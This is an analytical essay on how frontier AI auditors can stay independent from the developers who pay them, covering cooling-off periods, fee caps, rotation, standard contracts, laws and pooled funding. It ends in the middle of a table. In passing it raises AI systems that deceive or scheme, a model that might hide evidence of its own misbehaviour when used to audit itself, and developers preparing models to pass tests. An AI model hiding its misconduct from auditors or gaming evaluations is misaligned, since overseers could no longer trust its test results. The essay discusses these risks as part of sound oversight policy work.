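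An auditor's hope of working for a developer is harder to deal with than a shareholding, because there is nothing to sell and often nothing to disclose. Evaluators regularly meet possible employers through their work. In its February advertisement, Apollo told applicants that they would work directly with frontier developers and be among the first to use new models. That is a good reason to take the job, but it also appeals to someone who plans to join one of those developers in two years. Even if that person is not corrupt, they may prefer to write a polite report rather than a hostile one.

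People who move from a developer to an auditor know which records exist, which internal tests are weak and whom to ask. But they may also have to judge safeguards they helped design, or the work of close friends. People who move the other way take knowledge of the auditor's methods to the developer, which could then prepare its models for the tests.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a required gap before someone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want such gaps in both directions. A gap makes new auditors less likely to have to judge recent colleagues or their own recent work. It also makes a favourable report less useful for getting hired, because the job can't follow immediately.

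Barring researchers from auditing a former employer for one year would shrink an already small pool of staff. An auditor with ten qualified researchers, three of whom left OpenAI within the past year, would have seven available for an audit of OpenAI. The other three could still examine Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so this rule would exclude fewer people than a general ban on recent developer staff. But those three may be the only people who understand the part of OpenAI's training that the auditor most needs to check.

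A year away is also a bigger loss in AI than it would be in accounting, because a former employee's knowledge of how a developer trains its models may be out of date by the end of it. An auditor might then have paid a high salary for expertise it could not use when it was most valuable.

Rules that restrict where auditors' staff can work after they leave can discourage people from joining. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If METR's staff could not work for any company they had recently examined, a researcher who had examined several could be barred from many of the best-paid jobs in the field for a year. Recruits would reasonably want higher pay to accept that condition, which would add to the wage bill.

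Where a long gap would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, while someone with no such tie leads the audit. Auditors would have to justify any such exception and disclose it prominently. The danger is that the lead auditor could become a front while the subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues answer that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. Research on financial audits has found that such signatures improve results.

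A lead auditor's signature helps only if the auditor can understand the work. A lead auditor who can't tell whether the former employee's analysis is right has to take it on trust, much as the public does. The arrangement is therefore safer for a task that others can check, such as reproducing a test, than for a judgement about whether a developer's training method is sound.

### Ways to find more auditors

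Higher pay can attract people to auditing, but if auditors only outbid one another, they will pay more for the same researchers. Remedies are more useful when they bring in people who do not already work for an evaluator or a frontier developer.

Universities are the largest source of technical staff. Brundage and colleagues want to give graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors extra training so they can take part in audits. Many already have the technical skills, and some would welcome the income. An accreditation scheme could certify their knowledge, with separate qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work while they learned.

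Apollo is willing to hire self-taught evaluators, so at least some of the work seems open to people without formal training. Training is less likely to produce a forensic investigator quickly, because METR wants someone for that role who has already handled serious incidents. Students pose another problem, because many hope to work for a frontier developer after they graduate. Professors may be less likely to want such jobs, but they have less time to spend weeks in a company's offices.

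Governments can pay for some of this training. In 2024, NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing, including money for education and research, prizes, computing power and hiring into government. It also wanted the government to build its own ability to run evaluations. These measures could eventually increase the supply of trained people, but in the short run a government team competes with nonprofits for the same recruits.

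Auditors can also recruit foreign researchers, and nonprofits have an unusual advantage in doing so. METR says in its job advertisements that it can sponsor a type of US work visa without entering the annual lottery that ordinary companies face. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level of vetting.

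Subcontracting lets an auditor borrow skills it needs only occasionally. Brundage told Kahn that he wanted "dream teams" that might combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. The proposal that he and his colleagues published at the same time makes one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. This matters because two members of a team drawn from several organisations can easily each assume that the other has checked something that falls between their tasks.

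Such teams make better use of existing specialists but do not increase their number. If several audit firms hire the same few biosecurity experts, those experts can still work on only a limited number of audits at once. They would also become dependent on these firms, and a specialist who annoyed a large one could lose a lot of work.

Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed time, also let an auditor get an experienced person without persuading them to leave a well-paid job. The choice of lender is crucial, because a university researcher has no obvious interest in the result. Someone on loan from a frontier developer, however, expects to go back to it, and may still own its shares and report to its managers afterwards. An auditor could use such a person to explain how models are trained, preferably on an audit of some other company, but should not let them decide the audit's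 conclusions.

Automation may save the most labour. With good tools, one investigator might do work that once took a team. Apollo already uses automation to build, run and analyse evaluations. People can't read tens of thousands of agents' actions, so METR wants its forensic investigators to build tools that use language models to sort through them, group similar behaviour and flag signs of deception.

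Automated auditing tools also create new dependencies. They need large amounts of model use, some of which METR gets free from developers. If an auditor uses a company's model to look for its own misbehaviour, the model might overlook or hide the evidence. Using a rival's model would avoid this, but the company under audit may refuse to let its confidential records leave its own systems. Automation also does little to reduce the need for senior staff, because someone still has to decide whether the tools are missing anything.

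### Researchers who accept less

Auditors do not have to match every offer, because some people prefer the work. The best evidence is AISI, which reported more than 100 technical staff by January 2026. That makes it one of the field's largest teams, even though its top advertised package of £145,000 is only £9,000 above the bottom of Apollo's London range for control researchers.

That doesn't show that all of these people gave up a better offer. Some may not have had an offer from a frontier developer. Others may value the experience and plan to earn more later, or may want to stay in London. AISI also lets them work for a government that can get access to frontier models.

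METR's recent hires are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. METR cannot offer shares, but it has attracted experienced people such as Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI for years at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is a funder, however, so her move does not show what someone would give up by leaving a frontier developer. Other METR researchers joined straight from university and may have had no developer salary to lose. METR also offers base pay of up to $503,116 for ordinary technical posts, so many of its recruits are accepting less than they could earn elsewhere only in a limited sense.

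Auditors compete with developers on mission as well as pay, because people concerned about AI risk do not always choose to work for auditors. A researcher who wants to reduce the risk may instead join a developer to work on safety with its models and computing power, or to earn shares and donate part of their value.

Relying on people who will work for less also has drawbacks. Recruits who accept a pay cut because they fear an AI catastrophe may share assumptions about which risks matter, so even an auditor free of its clients' influence could overlook problems that interest its staff less. A modest salary is easiest to accept for people who are already rich, who in this field may be former employees of AI developers with valuable shares. They would have to sell those shares or stay off some of the audits they were hired to do.

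## Independence rules for auditors paid by their clients

Accountants have spent decades writing rules for auditors paid by the companies they examine, but AI auditors have few rules of their own. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with people who assess commercial AI products, concludes that the field lacks shared definitions of independence and conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator was "nearly impossible" for now.

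ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than financial accounts, distinguishes the party that commissions an audit from the party being audited. The audit firm BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points out that a regulator or another outsider can therefore commission the work. But AI companies usually hire their own auditors, and most of the proposed safeguards would leave this arrangement in place and limit the payment's influence on the audit.

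### Disclosure

Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under such a rule, Epoch would have had to name OpenAI as its funder when it released FrontierMath.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the remaining ones in the reports they affect. The commitment to reduce conflicts matters because an organisation that only disclosed them could take any client and leave readers to judge how the conflicts affected its reports.

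METR also labels each of its risk assessments "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 22 assessments METR listed up to September 2026, 19 were partnerships. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. The labels show that METR's work on American models has depended on the developers' cooperation, but not how much each developer contributed.

Readers also need to know what a company removed from a report. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is more useful than only disclosing that redactions exist, which doesn't let readers tell whether a company hid a trade secret or a problem.

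Readers cannot tell from a disclosure how to adjust a result. Suppose an auditor discloses that a developer provides 30 percent of its income and then reports that the developer's safeguards are adequate. A reader cannot know whether an auditor with no such tie would have reached the same conclusion. Disclosure works best when someone can act on it, for example by ordering a second audit or refusing to accept the first.

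METR's confidentiality policy covers its funding and its relationships with AI developers, so outsiders depend on METR to recognise and report its own conflicts of interest.

### Fees that depend on the result

A ban on result-based fees is the easiest safeguard to write and the least controversial. AEF-1 includes one, and Apollo Research follows the same rule in its own contracts. In *Independence and Safeguards*, UMass Chan Medical School makes a similar promise to companies that pay it to assess their medical AI products.

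The ban should cover bonuses for a good grade, fee refunds when a product fails, and final payments due only when the model is released. All three give the auditor a financial reason to report favourably. The last does so even though the contract doesn't directly reward a favourable report, because a finding that delays the release would also delay the auditor's payment.

UMass Chan's other rules may matter more than its promise about fees. Its assessors set the clinical scenarios, expected responses and scoring criteria before they look at a system's answers, so no one can argue afterwards about how many dangerous answers count as a failure. The company can correct facts but does not control the ratings or conclusions.

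Brundage and colleagues recommend the same practice, known as pre-registration, for frontier audits. They also want auditors to be free to expand an audit when they find something unexpected, because a rigid plan can shield a company from questions that nobody anticipated. Auditors can do both if they keep the original pass mark and report any added tests separately.

### Limits on fee dependence

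A fee cap limits the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client. Unlike a ban on result-based fees, it addresses the auditor's fear of losing that client. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should avoid "material" dependence on any client, and note that other fields typically set the threshold at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees.

If an auditor's *n* clients all pay the same amount, each provides 1/*n* of its fees. The auditor then needs at least ten clients to keep each one within 10 percent of fees, and at least seven to keep each within 15 percent, because six would each provide 16.7 percent.

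An auditor of hiring software can find ten customers, but a frontier evaluator has perhaps half a dozen possible clients. Even if it worked for all of them and charged them equally, it would exceed both limits. It can comply only if it has income from other sources. If it has *n* clients and each may supply at most a share *c* of its income, the other sources must supply at least 1 − *n* × *c*.

| Frontier developers paying equal fees | Other income needed under a 10% cap | Under a 15% cap | Under a 25% cap |
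|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 25% |
| 6 | 40% | 10% | None |
| 10 | None | None | None |

An auditor that earns $1 million from each of six developers would need about $670,000 more from other sources to meet a 15 percent cap on the share of income from any one client. Under a 10 percent cap, it would need $4 million more, and that money would have to come from several sources, because one new client paying $4 million would exceed the cap.

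Unequal fees make the problem much worse. If one of the six developers pays $3 million and the other five pay $600,000 each, the total is still $6 million, but the largest client provides half of it. The auditor would need $14 million more from other sources to reduce that client's share to 15 percent, or $24 million more to reduce it to 10 percent.

A cap can therefore discourage the deep audits that frontier models need. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two years of one person's work. Apollo had roughly 15 to 20 staff in January 2026, so this would take up between 10 and 13 percent of their time for a year. If income followed staff time, this one engagement would reach or exceed a 10 percent cap. Apollo may have grown since then, and OpenAI may not be paying the usual rate, but the example shows how little room such a cap leaves a small specialist.

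Brundage and colleagues write that auditors may struggle to keep each client below 10 or 15 percent of their income, because frontier AI is by definition a small part of the industry, and that this perhaps calls for a higher threshold. Under a 25 percent cap, an auditor could get all its income from four equal clients. But losing one of them would usually force it to dismiss people, so a higher cap makes the rule achievable partly by allowing the dependence it was meant to prevent.

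In accountancy, passing a fee threshold does not always bar a firm from an audit. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm that gets more than 15 percent of its fees from one publicly important client for two years running must have an outside accountant review its work. After five such years, it normally has to give up the audit. Britain is stricter with listed companies. A firm may not audit one if it expects that company to regularly provide more than 10 percent of its fee income. An AI standard could copy the international code and require a second team to check the work of any auditor above the threshold. That would suit a field with few clients, provided that the second team could get the same access.

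#### What counts towards the cap

Donations help an auditor stay under a cap on a client's share of its income only if the cap is measured against total revenue rather than fees. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, and the only paid contract it mentions is a small one with the European AI Office. Measured by fees alone, METR might appear to depend entirely on the AI Office, although it could lose the contract without much trouble. Total revenue is therefore the more sensible measure for nonprofits, and FAR.AI uses it for its 10 percent cap on combined income from for-profit developers.

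FAR.AI's cap is also much stricter than a limit on each client. It would let ten developers together provide only a tenth of an auditor's income, whereas a 10 percent limit per client would let them provide all of it.

Free model use complicates the calculation further. If an auditor has $8 million in revenue and one developer pays $800,000 of it, that developer's share is exactly 10 percent. If the developer also gives the auditor tokens worth $400,000, and the auditor counts them as income, the share rises to 14.3 percent. A rule could reasonably exempt tokens that the auditor uses only to test the donor's own model.

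Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could also stay under the limit by serving companies outside frontier AI, or by selling something other than audits. This makes the limit easier to meet, but it also makes the next safeguard more important.

### Separating audits from consulting

An auditor that also sells advice to a client can lose its advisory fees as well as the audit fee if it upsets that client. It may also end up checking its own work. If it helped a developer design a safeguard, for example, it would have to criticize its own advice to report that the safeguard doesn't work.

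Financial regulators in the United States bar an accounting firm from keeping the books or designing the financial information systems of a public company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want restrictions on non-audit services in AI too, with strict boundaries between those services and auditing.

A firm can separate auditing from advising in two ways. It can let one department audit a developer while another advises it, with rules to stop them sharing information. This reduces the risk that people will review their own work, but the firm's owners still profit from both contracts. The firm can instead refuse to advise any company it audits, which removes the commercial interest that separate departments leave in place.

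The line is also hard to draw in a field without settled standards. Chowdhury told Fathom, "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good." When a carmaker worries that an AI assistant will distract drivers, for example, no ready-made test exists, so her company and the client have to work out what to measure.

This can be proper, since the client knows things about its product that an outsider doesn't. But a financial auditor does not decide with each company what counts as a profit. An AI auditor that agrees its criteria with the client gives the client a say in the standard before testing begins. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, told Fathom that without common standards it is hard to compare numbers between firms and to keep auditors independent. A published standard would therefore protect independence even if it contained no rule about money.

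Separation rules and fee caps constrain different kinds of auditor. A small specialist such as Apollo may have little consulting to give up but will struggle to stay below a 10 percent fee cap. A very large firm such as Accenture could meet any cap, but a strict separation rule would force it to close its joint business group with Anthropic or stop evaluating the company.

A fee cap alone would favour large firms with many other interests in AI, while a separation rule alone would favour small firms that can't afford to lose a client. If a regulator adopted both at the levels used in accountancy, hardly anyone might qualify to audit a frontier developer.

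### Rotation

Rotation rules limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. They are meant to keep the two from becoming too comfortable with each other and to reduce the future fees the auditor might lose by reporting honestly.

The earlier leniency calculation gives a rough idea of when this helps. Honesty raised the small auditor's chance of losing its client by 40 percentage points, while leniency carried an expected loss of $150,000. Suppose each audit earns the auditor a profit of $250,000. Leniency is then profitable when the audits still to come are worth more than $375,000, which is the case as long as at least two remain.

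Under a ten-year limit, leniency would be more profitable than honesty for the auditor in the first eight audits, but not in the last two. Under a three-year limit, it would be more profitable only in the first audit. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, and they ignore the chance of winning the client back later, but they illustrate why a long limit does little to discourage leniency for most of an engagement.

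Accountancy rules limit how long an auditor can serve the same client. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a public company must be replaced after five years, though the firm can keep the client. The European Union also requires the firm to leave, normally after ten years. Changing only the partner costs less than changing the firm and brings in someone with fewer personal ties to the client, but the firm still has a financial reason to keep the client.

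Evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotation alone is not enough. The old rules there already set a three-year limit on how long a firm could audit a plant, yet false reports were common. The plants chose each successor, so a firm that had to leave one plant needed others to hire it, and a reputation for strictness would have made that harder.

Rotation has an extra drawback in frontier AI, where an auditor may need months to learn how a developer trains, monitors and uses its models. Some of that knowledge is lost with each change of auditor, and a new team may be easier to mislead. Rotation also requires more auditors. If only three organisations can assess a certain risk, and rotation bars one while a conflict of interest bars another, the developer can only hire the third, which then has no competition.

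Rotating the lead auditor every few years is probably a better rule for now than limiting how long a firm can audit the same developer. A limit on the firm would make more sense once developers have several credible replacements and someone checks that they don't just pick the most lenient one.

### Standard contracts and AEF-1

An auditor that negotiates alone with a large developer has little power to demand good terms. If every auditor uses the same minimum terms, a developer can't get weaker ones by choosing another auditor. Brundage and colleagues say standard contracts can help prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors and ensure a baseline of access, independence and reporting.

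METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND, SecureBio and three other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent outside evaluations. It has rules on payment and disclosure and, as Brundage and colleagues describe, also covers methods. Evaluators choose their own metrics, ways of drawing out a model's abilities, and criteria for success or failure, rather than merely confirming an approach the company selected.

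A developer could pay a fair fixed price, disclose it, and still get the answer it wanted by insisting on an easy test. The rule on methods addresses this influence, which payment rules miss, but it does not help if the contract covers the wrong subject.

The evaluators wrote AEF-1 themselves. They know which contract terms have caused trouble, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet. A few members would probably not have accepted a fee cap that put them out of business. Developers remain free to hire an evaluator who ignores the standard.

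METR's terms have become firmer over time. When it explained why its early pilots were not audits, METR said that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments, which it did not yet have. For the 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote a private report for each participating company. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but "had no editorial control".

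A company still has considerable power if it can remove the facts that would have persuaded readers, even though it cannot make METR change a conclusion. METR's statement about important redactions makes this arrangement tolerable, and a standard contract should guarantee every auditor the right to make such a statement.

OpenAI took a step towards common terms in December 2025, when it published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. The excerpts show other evaluators what a developer has accepted, which should help them negotiate. A full template would be better, because excerpts may leave out an important clause.

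### Who enforces the rules

Most of these safeguards depend on someone noticing when an auditor breaks them. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, told Fathom that people will always perceive a loss of impartiality in a pay-for-play business. He proposes accreditors to oversee the audit firms and make sure that everyone follows the rules. Brown would build accreditation first because clients can't tell which auditors are able to do the work.

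Membership bodies could provide some of this discipline. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, peer review and published disciplinary outcomes, with removal from the register in serious cases. It also suggests that members' contracts let the professional body see client information for oversight. Without that clause, an auditor accused of leniency towards a client could cite confidentiality as a reason not to disclose its work.

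An accreditor funded by auditors' fees loses income when it expels a member, so it has a conflict of interest similar to the one it is supposed to address. That is one argument for the stronger body that Brundage and colleagues propose, a nonprofit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up after the Enron scandal. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

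Liability could support these bodies, but its extent is unclear. Fathom says it is unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is responsible when a product passes an audit and later causes harm. The auditor's loss from exposure in the leniency model is therefore uncertain. Partnership on AI wants auditors to carry professional insurance once the market offers it. Insurance would give injured people someone able to pay, but it would also reduce the auditor's losses from its own mistakes.

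### What laws and public commitments require

The most detailed independence clause is in Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It requires them to undergo an independent audit every year "at their own expense" and includes safeguards for the auditors' independence.

An auditor under Article 37 can't accept a fee that depends on the result. It must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell them for 12 months afterwards. It can audit the same platform for no more than ten consecutive years. It also needs proven expertise and objectivity.

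The article sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income one platform can provide. Its ban on consulting covers only services related to the audited matters, so an accounting firm could still sell a platform tax advice worth far more than the audit. The platform also selects the auditor, so a strict firm can lose the contract long before the ten years end.

New York City's Local Law 144 has shorter rules for a simpler audit. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have had an independent auditor audit it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The city's rules bar anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool from being the auditor. They also bar anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

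Those rules would keep out a vendor's own staff and shareholders, but they do not cap fees, require rotation or specify who must pay. An employer or vendor can hire the same small firm every year, even if that firm has no other clients.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering frontier evaluators. Signatories don't need an outside evaluator if they can't find a qualified one or if their model is similar to ones already shown to be safe. The code leaves fees to the developer and the evaluator, but signatories are supposed to provide in-kind support by giving outside evaluators adequate free access to models after release. Free access for a range of evaluators is less worrying than credits for one favoured partner, though the developer still decides whom to admit.

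| Rule | Who may audit | Who selects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Independent experts, with limits on related consulting and length of service | The platform | The platform |
| New York City Local Law 144 and its rules | Anyone impartial with no role in the tool and no financial interest in the employer or vendor | Not specified; usually the employer or vendor | Not specified |
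| EU code of practice | Qualified independent external evaluators | The developer | Fees not specified; free model access after release |

A stricter test of independence will leave fewer qualified evaluators, which makes it easier for a developer to say that it couldn't find one and claim the exception. A tough fee cap could therefore lead to fewer outside evaluations, at least until more auditors enter the field.

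California legislators have considered registration and certification for AI auditors. The 2025 version of the bill AB 1405 proposed that anyone conducting AI audits required by state law register with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. A public register makes it easier to find auditors and complain about them, but it does not change who pays them.

Another California bill, SB 813, went further in its early 2025 form by proposing that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, taking into account each body's independence from the AI industry. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm, which would have given them good reason to look for the body most likely to certify their models. The official check on each certifier's independence would have had to be strong enough to outweigh the pressure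 to compete for developers by being lenient.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is much less demanding. Its voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator includes no test of independence or rule about payment. Anthropic's criteria, which exclude evaluators that depend on it financially, are stricter, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should give auditors steadier demand, but the market may be too small for the usual caps on the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client. If the law covers about six developers that pay similar fees, and two firms split the work equally, each client would provide a third of its auditor's fees. Under a 15 percent cap, no specialist could rely on the Illinois audits for all its income. It would need donors or other customers, or someone other than the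 developers would have to pay for the audits.

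## Paying auditors without letting the audited company choose them

A company can pay for its audit without choosing the auditor. Who chooses matters at least as much as who pays, because a strict auditor has less to fear if the client can't replace it with a lenient one. According to research cited in *Outsider Oversight*, car owners who can pick their own inspector favour lenient ones, and emissions testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Raji and colleagues therefore see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund.

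Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, covering subjects from children's products to nursing homes. In nine, the audited company selected and paid the auditor. In the other four, a regulator selected and paid the auditor, which was always a public body. None used private auditors selected and paid by someone other than the audited company, so a scheme of that kind for AI would have few models apart from experiments such as the one in Gujarat.

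The main alternatives for AI differ in who pays, who chooses and who reads the result.

| Design | Who supplies the money | Who selects the auditor | Who sees the report | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers, perhaps with donors or governments | The fund's administrator | The administrator and the company; the public if the fund's rules require it | Contributors control the fund or leave it |
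| Levy run by a regulator | Companies, under a legal duty | The regulator | The regulator and the company; the public if the law requires it | Politicians weaken the regulator, or it acts too slowly |
| Payment by insurers or business customers | The insurer or customer | The insurer or customer | Whoever ordered the audit | The payer bears too little of the possible harm |
| Audits by government staff | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The government | Officials; the public often gets only a summary | The government lacks skilled staff or wants a particular answer |

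### A fund fed by capital spending

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which was the beginning of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to do something similar before an AI disaster by paying into a common fund that would select and pay their assessors.

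Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly data centres and chips. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated this spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion for each leading company, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. They compared this to the average audit fees of large listed American companies. Donors could add to the total.

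Spending has since risen above that range. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion over the year, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At 0.05 percent, those plans would yield about $363 million, an average of $91 million per company. Both figures are upper bounds, because some of the spending is for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and other things unrelated to general-purpose AI.

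The result depends heavily on how much of the spending counts. The staff numbers below are based on an assumed cost of $464,000 per person per year, the figure implied by AVERI's launch budget.

| Share of the $725 billion that counts | Yearly contributions | Staff the money could support |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $363 million | About 780 |
| 50% | $181 million | About 390 |
| 25% | $91 million | About 195 |
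| 10% | $36 million | About 80 |

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues assume in *Public vs Private Bodies* that some model and security audits would need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, weak security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. A team of 12 for each kind of risk at each of six developers comes to 288 people. Employing them all year would cost about $134 million, and repeating a fifth of their work would bring the total to about $160 million.

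That is less than half of the upper bound, so the companies could afford it. Staff would be harder to find, because 288 people is close to the size of the whole specialised workforce in January 2026. A fund that tried to spend $363 million in its first year would probably raise salaries more than the number of audits.

Tying contributions to capital spending makes the fund grow with the industry, but also exposes it to swings in that spending. Based on the four companies' figures, the upper bound would have risen from $205 million in 2025 to $363 million in 2026. Auditors can't hire that fast, and a fall of the same size would force them to lay people off. Basing each year's contribution on a three-year average of capital spending would reduce these swings.

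The formula also misses some developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so part of the spending behind their models appears in other companies' accounts. To charge them fairly, the fund would have to count rent as well as construction, without charging twice for the same data centre.

### How a fund would choose auditors

Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Using a separate administrator would ease the worry that competitors break antitrust law by pooling money. The nonprofit would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience in attacking models and good internal security, and approve a list of evaluation methods. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel. The proposal does not specify who would see their reports.

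An auditor paid this way would no longer depend on any one developer, but it might get its entire income from the fund. If a developer persuaded the fund's administrator to drop a strict auditor, the auditor would lose all its clients at once, not just that developer. The administrator should therefore have to give reasons for removing an auditor, and the auditor should be able to appeal to someone outside the fund.

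Assigning auditors to companies at random would make favouritism harder, as it did in Gujarat. Random assignment works best where many auditors can do the same job, which is more true of audits of hiring software than of frontier models.

The fund would also need its own checks for conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, includes an employment check. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators' ties to industry and donors, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that this check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A fund that accepted everyone who met AEF-1 could assign a developer's former consultant to audit that developer.

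Auditors paid from a central fund can still fear losing access to the companies they audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Companies that join the fund would therefore have to promise to admit whichever auditor it selects, on the same terms each time. As a penalty for breaking such a promise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds material without good reason, as financial auditors may do when a client keeps records from them.

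### The AI Safety Fund

Frontier developers have already helped finance a shared fund, though it pays for research. The Frontier Model Forum launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum gives only a total, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies contributed.

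An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory committee of independent experts. Meridian also planned to draw on the technical and operational expertise of the Forum's member companies, according to its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). That was practical, because the companies know their systems best, but it gave the funders a way to influence the fund's work.

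In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body founded by the four contributing companies, has managed the fund directly since then. Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's independent role as a precedent a month after the announcement, when that role was already ending. Nobody has reported a dispute behind this, but the change shows that a fund's independence can depend on one small organisation staying open. A fund for audits should name a successor to its manager in its founding rules.

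The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, selected from over 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, which also test developers' models. Apollo's grant was for tools to detect scheming by AI agents. Apollo refuses grants from organisations it evaluates, and this one came from a fund that OpenAI had helped to finance. Apollo's rule would be clearer if it covered money received through an intermediary, as FAR.AI's income cap covers money from charities acting on a developer's behalf.

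None of the 11 projects audited a named developer, so the fund is evidence that rival companies will pool money and let others choose the recipients, but not that they will accept an auditor they didn't pick. The fund, about $10 million, is also less than 3 percent of what Koivula and Tlaie's rate could yield from the four companies in 2026.

### Levies and the PCAOB

A levy makes contributions a legal duty, so a company can't avoid paying or punish a strict auditor by leaving the scheme. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is funded this way. The board proposes a yearly budget, roughly $400 million in 2025, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve. The PCAOB then bills listed companies and securities brokers and dealers for most of the cost. The amount a listed company pays depends on its market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing.

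This money pays the PCAOB's staff to write standards for audit firms, inspect samples of their work and punish serious failures. None of it pays for audits of companies' accounts. Congress created the PCAOB after Enron to supervise audit firms, but each listed company still hires its own audit firm through a committee of its board and pays it separately.

The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for financing a body that oversees AI auditors, but not for paying the auditors themselves. Oversight seems to improve auditors' work. One study cited in *Outsider Oversight* found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies.

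Other levies fund the examination itself. American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own staff review their products. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank by an outside expert, choose the expert itself and make the bank pay. The expert reports to the regulator. A levy for private AI audits would require a similar arrangement. But the regulator orders these reviews case by case, usually when it already has a concern, and often lets the bank appoint the expert, subject to the regulator's approval.

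Kalkar and colleagues look to finance and public health for ways to separate who pays from who evaluates without making taxpayers pay. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion in AI auditing. The 288-person scheme described above would cost about 0.02 percent of the four companies' planned capital spending. A levy could also work for ordinary commercial AI, but the regulator would have to match thousands of employers and software vendors with auditors every year.

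### Why insurers might want accurate audits

An insurer loses money if it charges a dangerous company too little. Brundage and colleagues therefore call insurers "natural principals" for auditing services, meaning buyers who have their own reasons to want accurate findings. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) develops this argument and proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurer assess the risk, with its own staff or by hiring an evaluator.

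Weil's main precedents are insurers that funded safety testing of electrical products and cars. In 1894, American fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. It became Underwriters Laboratories, now one of the best-known product testing organisations. Car insurers, who pay for crashes, finance the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

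The argument is weaker for disasters too large to insure. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion. This figure and the others here are invented.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
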